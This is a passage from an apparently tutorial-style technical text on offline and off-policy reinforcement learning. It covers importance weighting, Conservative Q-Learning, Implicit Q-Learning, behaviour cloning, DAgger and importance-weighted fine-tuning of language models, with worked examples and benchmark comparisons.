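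*Emphatic* methods reweight the states. Each record gets an emphasis $F_t=1+\gamma\rho_{t-1}F_{t-1}$, which grows while the agent behaves as the target policy would and returns to 1 after the agent takes an action the target policy never takes. In the example, the emphasis is 1 in state 1 and averages 199 in state 2. The average push becomes 0.5 × 0.98 − 0.5 × 199 × 0.04 = −3.5, so $w$ shrinks. Similar weights in the actor's update also restore the term that Degris and colleagues dropped from the policy gradient.

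The emphatic repair is sound in theory, but it brings back a product of ratios, so the emphasis can be far from its average of 199. After ten moves to state 2 in a row, which happens about once in a thousand tries, it is about 1,900, and its variance in this example is infinite. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues claimed the first success of an emphatic method on widely used deep learning benchmarks, in simulated robot tasks.

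Most practical systems, including SAC, rely on stabilisers that need less computation. A *target network*, such as $\bar Q_1$ or $\bar Q_2$, is a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the bootstrapped values. It slows the feedback but does not necessarily stop it. If the learner in the two-state example freezes its targets, fits $w$ to them completely and then refreshes them, each round multiplies $w$ by 1.19.

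Normalising the activations inside the critic (*layer normalisation*) may help more. Murphy reports a 2024 proof that bootstrapped learning with a neural network converges even on off-policy data. The proof requires that the critic normalises its inputs in this way, that its second-to-last layer is wide enough to represent the true values, and that the weights of its last layer stay bounded. These conditions keep the estimates from growing without limit, but they do not change which states the buffer contains, so a critic can converge and still be least accurate in the states the new policy visits most.

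## Training from a fixed dataset

Soft Actor-Critic needs new data to correct its overestimates of how valuable an action is. With a fixed dataset, an overestimate can last through the whole of training, and a learner that chooses actions by their estimated value is likely to choose overestimated ones.

The problem arises whether the learner maximises an importance-weighted estimate or a Q-function.

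### Maximising a weighted estimate

Importance weighting gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's value when the policy was chosen without using the log. Training selects a policy because its estimate on that log is high, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

Suppose the music app's log has 1,000 records, each from a different listener. The old policy chose between songs A and B by coin toss, and every logged reward is −1 because listeners skipped every song. A new policy that plays each of these listeners the song the old policy did *not* play has importance weights of 0, so the ordinary estimate of its value is 0. A policy that repeats every logged choice has weights of 2 and an estimate of −2. If listeners skip everything, both policies have a true value of −1, but the learner will pick the first because its estimate is higher. The support condition doesn't prevent this,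 since it holds whenever the coin could have picked either song, as it could for every listener here.

Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change which policy is better, but it reverses the learner's choice. The rewards are now all +1, so the policy that avoids the log still gets an estimate of 0, while the one that repeats it gets 2. Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims called this "propensity overfitting". As *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) explains, when all rewards are positive the learner maximises the sum of the weights instead of the policy's value. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), Swaminathan and Joachims also warned that the estimate has unbounded variance when logged probabilities can be close to zero. They addressed this by penalising policies whose estimates have high variance.

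They then proposed training on the self-normalised estimate instead. In the example, every policy that repeats at least one logged choice now gets exactly −1, and adding 2 to the rewards raises each of these estimates by 2. A policy that repeats none of the logged choices gets 0/0, which is undefined. *Enhancing Counterfactual Classification via Self-Training* (2021) mentions a later method, BanditNet, which applies a related idea to deep networks by subtracting a baseline from the rewards.

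Self-normalisation has its own weakness when rewards differ. Suppose the old policy plays songs A and B equally often, A earns one minute, B earns two, and nobody has ever played song C. A new policy that splits its plays between A and B gets a correct estimate of 1.5. If it replaces A with C, only the plays of B have any weight, and the estimate rises to 2. If C earns nothing, the true value has fallen to 1. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) identifies this incentive to favour unlogged actions in policies that can move beyond the range of the logged actions. The average weight drops from 1 to 0.5, which is a sign of the problem, but the self-normalised estimate divides it out.

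Training can also favour a policy because of a lucky outcome in the log. If one of the 1,000 listeners happened to stay for ten minutes, a policy that repeats the logged choice for that listener and avoids the logged choices for all the others has a self-normalised estimate of ten minutes.

Levine and colleagues argue that importance weighting can support only modest departures from the behaviour policy. For example, suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of 20 steps, and the log holds 10,000 trajectories. By the usual approximation, the log provides as much information as about 4,600 trajectories from a target policy that takes one action 60% of the time, 21 if it takes that action 80% of the time, and less than one at 90%. A learner that strays far from the behaviour policy is therefore comparing estimates that are mostly noise.

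### How overestimates spread through a Q-function

Q-learning needs no importance weights, but its target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, takes a maximum over every available action, including those the dataset does not contain. Because the maximum picks the highest estimate, it tends to pass overestimates into the target and leave out underestimates.

Suppose the app plays songs indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, and the log contains many plays of A and B but none of C. Always playing B is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 minutes. If the network's estimate for C is always one minute above its estimate for B, the target for B is 2 + 0.9 × (Q(B) + 1), and Q(B) settles at 29. If the estimate for C is always 10% higher than for B, Q(B) settles at 200, ten times too high, even though the log contains many accurate records of B. At 12% higher, the estimates grow without limit.

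Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this *extrapolation error*. They tested how much it matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using an actor-critic method called DDPG. One DDPG agent controlled the robot and produced the data, while a second trained on the data without ever acting. They tried three datasets:

- the full replay buffer from a million steps of training with a lot of random exploration;
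- a buffer that both agents learned from at the same time, as the first agent filled it;
- a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task.

The second agent did much worse than the first on all three, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The most surprising result came from the shared buffer, where the agent that never acted did worse in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm on the same data. On the expert data, it soon learned to prefer actions that the expert never took and failed to learn the task.

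Fujimoto and colleagues point out that reweighting the training loss would not help with actions that are missing from the dataset. A follow-up on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that the existing algorithms also did worse than the policy that collected the data.

Expert data can be harder for an off-policy algorithm to learn from than random data. D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, scores policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. On expert data from a simulated two-legged walker, Soft Actor-Critic scored −0.3, while a policy that copied the data scored 125.7. On random data from a running robot called HalfCheetah, Soft Actor-Critic scored 30.5 and copying scored 2.1. Random data are probably easier because they contain some evidence about most actions, so the algorithm is less likely to overestimate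 an action's value without data to correct it.

### Restricting the policy to familiar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' solution, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), considers only actions that resemble those in the dataset. For each state, it works as follows.

1. A generative model, trained on the dataset, proposes several actions that the behaviour policy might plausibly have taken.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most a fixed amount.
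3. The critics rate the adjusted proposals, and the policy takes the highest-rated one.

The Q-target uses the same procedure in the next state, so the maximum no longer runs over all actions. The target also blends two critics' estimates, giving more weight to the lower one. BCQ copies the behaviour policy when it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are unlimited.

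BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. On the expert dataset, plain copying did best, as expected. Another dataset came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with heavy noise otherwise. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, which copying could not do.

Fujimoto and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified version that keeps a table of values and allows only recorded actions. If the environment is deterministic and the data come from whole trajectories, this version finds the best policy possible with those actions, which does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The guarantee fails in a random environment, because an action recorded only once may have turned out well by luck.

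### Conservative Q-Learning

Behaviour constraints like BCQ's usually require a model of the behaviour policy, and this can be hard to fit when the data come from several sources. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the values instead. Their method, CQL, lets the policy choose any action but lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. The critic minimises

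$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\sum_a\hat b(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Bigr]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a)-y\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Both averages are over the dataset, $\hat b(a\mid s)$ is the share of records in state $s$ that contain action $a$, and $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target. The last term is the ordinary squared error, and the bracket after $\alpha$ is the new penalty. The penalty is a softened maximum of the values in each state minus the average value of the logged actions, so it is large when the highest value belongs to an action that the log rarely contains.

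Suppose a state has three actions with values of 1, 2 and 5, and the records in that state are split evenly between the first two, so the third is unsupported. The slope of the penalty with respect to each action's value is $\alpha$ times the difference between the action's softmax probability, $e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}$, and its share of the data.

| Action | Value | Softmax probability | Share of data | Slope ÷ α | Value after one step |
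|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.48 | 1.48 |
| Second | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 2.45 |
| Third | 5 | 0.94 | 0 | +0.94 | 4.06 |

The last column shows the values after one gradient step of size 1 with $\alpha=1$. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the unsupported action loses value and the others gain. As training continues, the squared error pulls the values of the two logged actions back towards their targets. The third action has no records, so the squared error doesn't affect it and its value keeps falling.

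With continuous actions, the sum inside the logarithm becomes an integral, which the learner estimates from sampled actions. The estimate requires importance weights, but these correct only for how the learner sampled the actions, so CQL still needs no behaviour probabilities. The weights were noisy on tasks with a 24-joint robot hand, where a variant that uses the previous version of the policy to avoid them was more stable.

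#### What the lower bound covers

CQL is "conservative" because it aims to estimate a policy's value at or below the true value. A simpler penalty, which only lowers values, gives a lower bound on the Q-function for every action in every logged state if $\alpha$ is large enough. The full penalty is less pessimistic overall because it also raises the values of logged actions. This can leave individual actions overestimated, as the first two are after one step in the table, so the full penalty guarantees a lower bound only on the *average* value under the policy.

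When the penalty lowers the values of the policy's own actions, the amount of pessimism in a state is $\alpha$ times

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat b(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

plus the discounted pessimism from later states. This sum is the variance of the one-step importance ratio. It is zero if the policy copies the data, 0.04 for a 60/40 policy on coin-toss data, and 2.25 for the music app policy that reverses an 80/20 split. CQL therefore penalises a policy in proportion to the quantity that would make an importance-weighted estimate of it unreliable.

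The proofs for this version require every action to appear at least once in each logged state. This excludes fully unsupported actions like the third one above, whose ratio would be infinite. The proofs also require $\alpha$ to be large enough to outweigh sampling error, and the policy to change slowly as the Q-function changes. The main results are for tables of values, with extensions to linear functions and an idealised kind of neural network. The bound applies only to states in the dataset, and the finished policy may reach others.

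#### What α does

A larger $\alpha$ makes the lower bound safer but can make the critic rank a better action below a worse one. Suppose song A makes up 99% of the log and song B makes up 1%, and that A again earns an average reward of one minute and B earns two. With a single decision and no other songs, training the critic to completion gives these values.

| α | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
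|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | −1.92 | A |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | −0.19 | A |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.41 | B |

In a log of 1,000 records, B has only ten plays, so some caution is sensible. In a log of a million, B has 10,000 plays and is clearly better, but the table is the same because the penalty depends on proportions, not counts. Engineers should therefore lower $\alpha$ as the dataset grows. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the $\alpha$ needed for the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records per state, so four times as much data halves it.

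Kumar and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ automatically for continuous actions and chose a fixed value by hand for Atari games. They built the continuous version by adding about 20 lines of code to Soft Actor-Critic, and slowed the policy's learning because the theory requires it.

#### How well it works

CQL's biggest gains came on mixed or limited data.

| D4RL dataset | Soft Actor-Critic | Copying | CQL |
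|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert data | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Walker, random and expert data mixed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand with a pen, human data | 6.3 | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| Robot hand with a pen, "cloned" data | 23.5 | 56.9 | 39.2 |

The maze requires the learner to join pieces of several trajectories, none of which is good on its own, and copying cannot do that. On Atari with 1% of the usual data, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two other methods. With 10% of the data, it scored slightly lower than another method on two of the five games.

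Kumar and colleagues write that only CQL improved on copying in the robot-hand tasks, but in the last row CQL scored below copying by enough to cancel its gains elsewhere. Across all eight robot-hand datasets, CQL's scores total 93.6 and copying's total 93.9. The evidence that CQL makes better use of human demonstrations than plain copying is therefore weak.

### Implicit Q-Learning

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never evaluates an action outside the dataset during training. It estimates how good the better logged actions are and uses that estimate in place of the maximum over all actions.

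To do this, it fits a state value $V(s)$ to the Q-values of the logged actions with a lopsided squared error. With $u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the loss is $\tau u^2$ when $u$ is positive and $(1-\tau)u^2$ when it is negative. The resulting $V(s)$ is an *expectile*. If half the logged actions in a state have a Q-value of 1 and half have a Q-value of 2, $V(s)$ is the average, 1.5, at $\tau=0.5$, and rises to 1.7 at $\tau=0.7$ and 1.9 at $\tau=0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the highest value that the data support, according to *HOFLON* (2025), a study of industrial process control. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as a typical choice.

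The critic then moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, which involves no new action. To obtain a policy, IQL copies the logged actions but gives each one a weight of

$$\exp\bigl(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\bigr).$$

*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes $\beta$ as moving the resulting policy between the behaviour policy and the greedy one. With the 99/1 log, $\beta=0$ copies the behaviour policy and plays B 1% of the time, which rises to 17% at $\beta=3$ and more than 99% at $\beta=10$. These weights favour good actions but, unlike importance weights, do not correct for the behaviour policy's preferences.

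IQL is simple, but its results depend on specific design choices. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed these one at a time and measured the total score. Setting the expectile too high lowered it by 16.2%, and leaving out reward normalisation lowered it by 17.2%.

The three methods forbid different things.

| Method | What it forbids | How an unsupported action can still get through |
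|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Choosing actions unlike those in the data | The generative model proposes one by mistake |
| CQL | Nothing outright, but it lowers the values of unsupported actions | α is too small to cancel the overestimate |
| IQL | Evaluating actions outside the data during training | The policy network blends two logged actions |

IQL's weakness is clearest with continuous actions. If half the logged drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that can represent only one preferred steering angle may learn to drive straight at it. The critic can't correct this error because training never uses the policy's own actions.

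### Choosing how pessimistic to be

Each method has a setting that determines how far the policy may depart from the data, and a poor value can erase the method's benefit. Recent methods are designed to be less sensitive to this setting or to vary it from state to state.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps CQL's penalty but replaces its one-step target with a multi-step return that has no importance ratios. This return is biased, so the estimates converge to the value of a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. The bias is useful with a fixed dataset because values closer to the data need less of a penalty.

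These are the average scores per dataset from their D4RL experiments.

| Tasks | Copying | CQL | IQL | Kim and Oh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (15 datasets) | 49.6 | 67.3 | 68.9 | 83.5 |
| Robot hand (8 datasets) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 14.8 | 20.8 |
| Mazes (6 datasets) | 20.0 | 50.6 | 63.0 | 66.3 |

The lead over newer methods is smaller. The closest rival averaged 79.6 on the locomotion tasks, and another scored slightly higher than the new method on the robot hand. On the walker tasks, the new method was also much less sensitive to $\alpha$ than CQL. When Kim and Oh combined the same penalty with Retrace, which caps importance ratios, it learned faster at first but its performance later fell, which they attribute to having to estimate the behaviour policy. Their own method can do worse on low-quality data, probably because it pulls the values towards the policy that produced the data.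 They also prove that the *mixture* is at least as good as the behaviour policy, but this guarantee does not cover the learned policy on its own.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) adjusts IQL's expectile in each state. It trains several value networks and lowers the expectile where their disagreement is large relative to typical prediction errors on held-out data. On nine locomotion datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 78.3 for CQL. EDAC, which uses a large group of critics, scored 92.9 but needed about ten times as much memory.

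The improvement over IQL may not be real. On one Hopper dataset, Upadhyay reports an average of 101.6 over three runs, but one of those runs scores only 59.3 in the tests of individual components. The caption of the main results suggests that the reported averages use each run's best score, which may explain the gap. With 59.3 in place of 101.6, UNIQ's overall average would be 80.5, slightly below IQL's. UNIQ also subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from its targets, and setting this multiple to 1 lowered the Hopper score to 13.7. Upadhyay sets the multiple separately for each task, so the degree of pessimism is not yet set automatically.

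Another approach changes which actions enter the target. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) computes a cautious value as the mean of two critics' estimates minus half their difference. This equals the lower of the two estimates, which Soft Actor-Critic already uses. The new step is to shift the policy's action slightly in the direction that raises the cautious value, then use the shifted action in the update. The method relies on the critics disagreeing about unfamiliar actions, so it doesn't help when both make the same mistake.

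### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reports that on many benchmark datasets, offline learners produce good and safe policies even when the rewards are wrong, such as when they are zero everywhere or the negatives of the true rewards. A learner that collected its own data would normally fail with such rewards.

Li's explanation combines pessimism with the limited range of the data. A pessimistic learner has an incentive to stay where it has data and to avoid states that would later force it outside the data. If the data come mostly from competent behaviour, a learner that stays close to them will also behave competently.

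Suppose all the logged trips of a delivery robot stay on the pavement, and someone reverses the sign of the reward so that each step of a normal trip earns −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing normally is worth −10. An ordinary learner might overestimate the value of an unlogged action, such as driving into the road, at 0 and choose it. If a pessimistic learner values that action at −20, the robot stays on the pavement and completes its deliveries, even though every step earns a negative reward.

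This robustness makes it harder to check a learned objective. A policy trained with a reward model learned from human judgements might have behaved just as well with no reward at all, so engineers who see it behave well may wrongly conclude that the reward model is right. An error in the reward model could then surface when someone lowers the pessimism, adds more varied data or lets the robot continue learning in the world, because each of these gives the policy more freedom to pursue the reward. Li argues that researchers should account for this effect when interpreting offline benchmarks.

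Engineers can test whether a policy's good behaviour depends on the reward by training again on the same dataset, once with the rewards set to zero and once with their signs reversed. If the new policies perform about as well as the original, the original's good behaviour is not evidence that the reward is correct.

Li also suggests using the effect deliberately, by choosing data that keep a learner with an imperfect reward close to desirable behaviour. Data selection then becomes part of the safety design, because if a log includes many dangerous actions, pessimism does much less to keep the learner away from them, and a wrong reward may favour them.

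## Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations are recordings of a person, or a more capable program, doing the task well. The recorded actions are mostly good, so a learner that has them needs to try fewer dangerous actions while exploring. However, demonstrations rarely include action probabilities, often lack rewards, and contain few mistakes to learn from.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

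The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning. A network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded state by maximising the sum of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the recorded state-action pairs. Every pair has weight 1, so the method uses no importance ratios.

A policy that copies the demonstrator imperfectly makes a mistake, reaches a state the recordings don't contain, and is then more likely to make another mistake. Dean Pomerleau noticed this in 1988 when he trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer a van. The human driver never strayed far from the path, so the recordings had no examples of how to get back to it.

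In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much this can cost. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of their argument. Suppose the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step until its first mistake, and then loses one unit of reward at every remaining step because it never gets back on track. A first mistake at step $t$ of an $H$-step task has probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $H-t+1$, so the expected loss is

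$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\min(H,\ \epsilon H^2).$$

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the sum is 37, so the copy loses more than a third of the reward even though it chooses the right action 99% of the time in familiar states. If each mistake lost only the reward for the step on which it happened, the loss would be 1. Doubling the length of the task from 50 to 100 steps more than triples the loss, from 11 to 37. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% reduces the loss over 100 steps to about 5.

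This is a worst case, since many tasks allow some recovery. A delivery robot that drifts a few centimetres on a wide pavement may still see a familiar view. When recovery requires new skills, importance weighting can't supply them, because the recordings contain no examples from the states where those skills are needed.

### DAgger

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed collecting the missing examples with a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation").

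1. The learner trains on the expert's demonstrations.
2. The learner runs its policy. In early rounds the expert may control some of the steps.
3. For every state reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these labelled states to the dataset, retrains on all of it, and returns to step 2.

The learner now trains on the states that its own mistakes lead to. How much this helps depends on how bad a single mistake is. Suppose an expert who took over after any one mistake would lose at most $\mu$ units of reward. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that DAgger then replaces the factor $H^2$ with $\mu H$. With $\mu=5$ and a 1% error rate in the states the learner visits, the bound over 100 steps is 5 units, compared with all 100 for behaviour cloning.

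If a mistake is irreversible, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$ and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no method of querying the expert beats behaviour cloning in the worst case. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), the quadratic lower bound holds even if the expert's policy is optimal.

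DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert. In theory, it needs at least on the order of $H$ rounds, so a 100-step task ($H = 100$) with one run per round would need about 10,000 labels, although *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) reports that a few rounds are enough in practice. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) notes that the procedure can be hard to carry out with a human expert. For example, a driver watching a recording has to judge, without feeling the car respond, how far she would have turned the wheel. The learner also has to make its mistakes before anyone can label them, which is a serious safety problem if it is driving in traffic.

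It is therefore worth checking first whether plain copying, or behaviour cloning, fails. *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016) describes a block-stacking test in which behaviour cloning did as well as DAgger.

### Adding demonstrations to a replay buffer

Behaviour cloning doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. If the demonstrator takes a wrong turn 5% of the time, an accurate copy does so too. The learner needs rewards to do better than the demonstrator.

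*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (DQfD), which Todd Hester and colleagues published in 2017, puts the demonstrations in the replay buffer and keeps them there permanently. The learner trains on them before it acts, then adds its own experience. Besides the usual temporal-difference errors, it minimises an extra loss on the demonstrated states:

$$\max_a\bigl[Q(s,a)+m(a)\bigr]-Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrated action, and $m(a)$ is zero for that action and a fixed positive margin for every other. Suppose the margin is 0.8, the demonstrated action has a value of 5 and another action has a value of 5.5. The loss is 6.3 − 5 = 1.3, and it reaches zero only when the demonstrated action's value is at least 0.8 higher than any other. The loss pushes down the values of actions that nobody demonstrated, which Q-learning would otherwise tend to overestimate. It also makes the demonstrator's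 mistakes harder to unlearn, because it favours the demonstrated action even where another would earn more reward.

DQfD samples demonstrations more often by giving them a priority bonus in prioritised replay. As usual with prioritised replay, the weights are not importance ratios between the learner's and demonstrator's policies.

Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data (RLPD), which Philip Ball and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs a version of Soft Actor-Critic without an imitation loss. It draws half of every batch from the prior data and half from new experience, and uses layer normalisation in the critics to limit overestimates. With 10,000 demonstrated transitions and a million new ones, the learner draws each demonstrated transition 100 times as often as each new one. With only 1,000 new transitions, it draws each demonstrated one a tenth as often. These proportions depend only on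 the sizes of the two datasets, so they are not importance ratios, which the one-step critic update doesn't need.

Competent demonstrators rarely crash, so their data contain few, if any, crashes. DQfD's margin loss discourages undemonstrated actions, but only in the states the demonstrator visited. RLPD has no such loss, so an agent trained with it may learn that an action is dangerous only by taking it.

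### Weighting actions by their advantage

*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR, 2019) and *advantage-weighted actor-critic* (AWAC, 2020) keep the simplicity of copying but give better actions more weight. Both train the policy to maximise

$$\sum_{(s,a)}\exp\bigl(\beta A(s,a)\bigr)\,\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where the *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Implicit Q-Learning uses the same kind of weight in its last step. With $\beta=1$, an action with an advantage of +1 has a weight of 2.72 and one with an advantage of −1 has a weight of 0.37. AWR estimates advantages from recorded returns. AWAC learns a Q-function by bootstrapping, so it can combine pieces of different trajectories and continue learning from new data.

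The exponential comes from finding the best policy within a set distance of the behaviour policy $b$. That policy is proportional to $b(a\mid s)\exp(\beta A(s,a))$. Dividing by $b(a\mid s)$ leaves the exponential, so the weight is proportional to the importance ratio for this ideal policy. The learner's current policy doesn't appear in the weight. The method needs no behaviour probabilities because the recorded actions already occur at the demonstrator's own rates.

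A soft preference for better actions may not be enough when most of the data are poor. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) lists scores for three locomotion datasets of mixed quality. AWAC, which gives better actions more weight, averages 34.9 and copying everything averages 26.9, but copying only the best tenth of the trajectories averages 59.7. The comparison does not measure AWAC's ability to improve with new data.

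### When the demonstrator knew more

Rewards can make matters worse if the demonstrator acted on something the log omits. Suppose a person steers the delivery robot and crosses a road 80% of the time. The other 20%, she hears a siren and waits, but the log records only the camera image, which looks the same in both cases. Crossing earns a reward of 1 and waiting earns 0.

Behaviour cloning learns to wait at random 20% of the time, so the robot will drive out in front of four out of five vehicles with sirens. Advantage weighting favours crossing even more, because crossing always went well in the demonstrations. With $\beta=3$, crossing has a weight of 1.82 and waiting has a weight of 0.09, so the new policy waits only about 1% of the time.

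A true importance ratio would not reveal the error. For a policy that always crosses, each recorded crossing has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The estimated value is 0.8 × 1.25 × 1 = 1, the highest possible, and the average weight is also 1, so the log appears to support the new policy fully. The only real fix is to change the data, either by recording the sound or by having the demonstrator steer from the camera image alone. The second option gives worse demonstrations, but they depend only on what the robot can observe.

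### Why true ratios teach so little

None of these methods uses the ratio of the learner's probability of an action to the demonstrator's. One reason is that the demonstrator's probabilities are unknown, though engineers can estimate them with a model. A more fundamental problem is that the ratio is smallest for the actions the learner most needs to learn.

Suppose the demonstrator takes an action half the time and the learner gives it a probability of 0.001, so the importance ratio is 0.002. In training, the upward push on the action's logit (the score from which the network computes its probability) is the weight times $1-\pi$. Copying uses a weight of 1, which gives a push of 0.999. Using the true ratio as the weight gives a push of about 0.002, 500 times weaker. If the learner already takes the action half the time, as the demonstrator does, the ratio is 1 and the push is 0.5, even though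 the learner has nothing left to learn about that action.

The gap narrows slowly as the probability rises. With two actions and small steps, raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 64 times as many updates with the true ratio as with copying. If the weight is a product over a whole trajectory, one low-probability action can also reduce the weight of every other action in it.

The ratio correctly measures how a small change to the current policy would affect its return. If the policy takes an action once in a thousand times, a small proportional increase in that frequency adds little to the return. But demonstrations are meant to move the learner to a distant policy, and knowing the effect of a small change doesn't help much with that.

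### Fine-tuning a language model on selected answers

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). *Supervised fine-tuning* on good answers is therefore behaviour cloning, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it. Developers usually select the answers first, for example by keeping only solutions that reach the right result.

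Qin and Springenberg build on older work to show that this selection turns copying into a rough form of reinforcement learning. Let $b$ be the policy that wrote the candidate answers, and let the reward $R$ be 1 for a selected answer and 0 for a rejected one. The model's expected reward is the average of the importance weight $x=\pi(\tau)/b(\tau)$ times $R(\tau)$. Since $x\ge 1+\ln x$ for any positive $x$,

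$$\mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{b(\tau)}R(\tau)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_b\bigl[R(\tau)\ln\pi(\tau)\bigr]+\text{constant}.$$

Maximizing the right side is ordinary fine-tuning on the selected answers, so this fine-tuning raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when $x=1$ and loosens as the model moves away from $b$. At $x=10$, for example, $1+\ln x$ is only 3.3.

Dropping the rejected answers makes training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that the objective then has an upper limit, whereas training that also lowered the log-probability of bad answers could keep lowering it without end. But the model then learns nothing from the failures. In Qin and Springenberg's example, the left of two levers succeeds half the time, the right lever always succeeds, and the behaviour policy chooses between them by coin toss. Two thirds of the successful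 pulls are of the right lever. A policy that imitates those pulls therefore succeeds 5/6 of the time, while one that only pulls the right lever always succeeds.

Selecting solutions by their final result also lets mistakes through. A solution that contains a faulty step but reaches the correct answer by luck earns a reward of 1, and the model copies the faulty step. But editing out every mistake would leave the model with no examples of noticing an error and going back.

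### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg's method, iw-SFT, tightens the bound by weighting each selected answer by $q(\tau)/b(\tau)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model. In the lever example, the first round of copying raises the right lever's probability to 2/3. If $q$ is then reset to the current model after each round, the next two rounds raise the probability to 4/5 and 8/9, and it approaches 1 with further rounds.

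The same process amplifies chance differences in the data. If both levers always paid and 55 of 100 recorded pulls happened to be of the right-hand lever, ten rounds would raise its probability to 88%, even though it is no better than the other. Qin and Springenberg recognise that the policy can collapse onto a single action, and they limit the weights to keep $q$ near $b$.

Their language-model experiment used 1,000 reasoning traces (written-out solutions) that they attribute to Google's Gemini. They could not obtain Gemini's probabilities, so they used the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as a substitute for $b$. The weight therefore measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, rather than the true importance ratio between the learner and the demonstrator. If the model's probability for a token has risen from 0.001 to 0.002, the token's ratio is 2 before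 clipping, even if the demonstrator's probability was 0.5 and the true ratio is 0.004. The substitution avoids the vanishing weights, but the derivation no longer strictly applies.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, iw-SFT solved 20 (66.7%) and ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces solved 17 (56.7%). Qin and Springenberg's model card also includes results for the 15 problems of the first AIME 2025 paper, which are not in the main results of their article. On these, iw-SFT solved 8 (53.3%) and ordinary fine-tuning solved 9 (60%). Over both sets, iw-SFT solved 28 of 45 problems and ordinary fine-tuning solved 26, which is too small a difference to establish an improvement.

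Evidence from other settings is also modest. On the three mixed locomotion datasets, a version of iw-SFT that samples better trajectories more often averaged 67.2, compared with 63.5 for the same method without importance weights and 72.6 for Conservative Q-Learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that iw-SFT behaved much like its own method during training but performed worse in the end, though researchers have less reason to tune a rival method well.

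### LUFFY and the dispute over unlikely tokens

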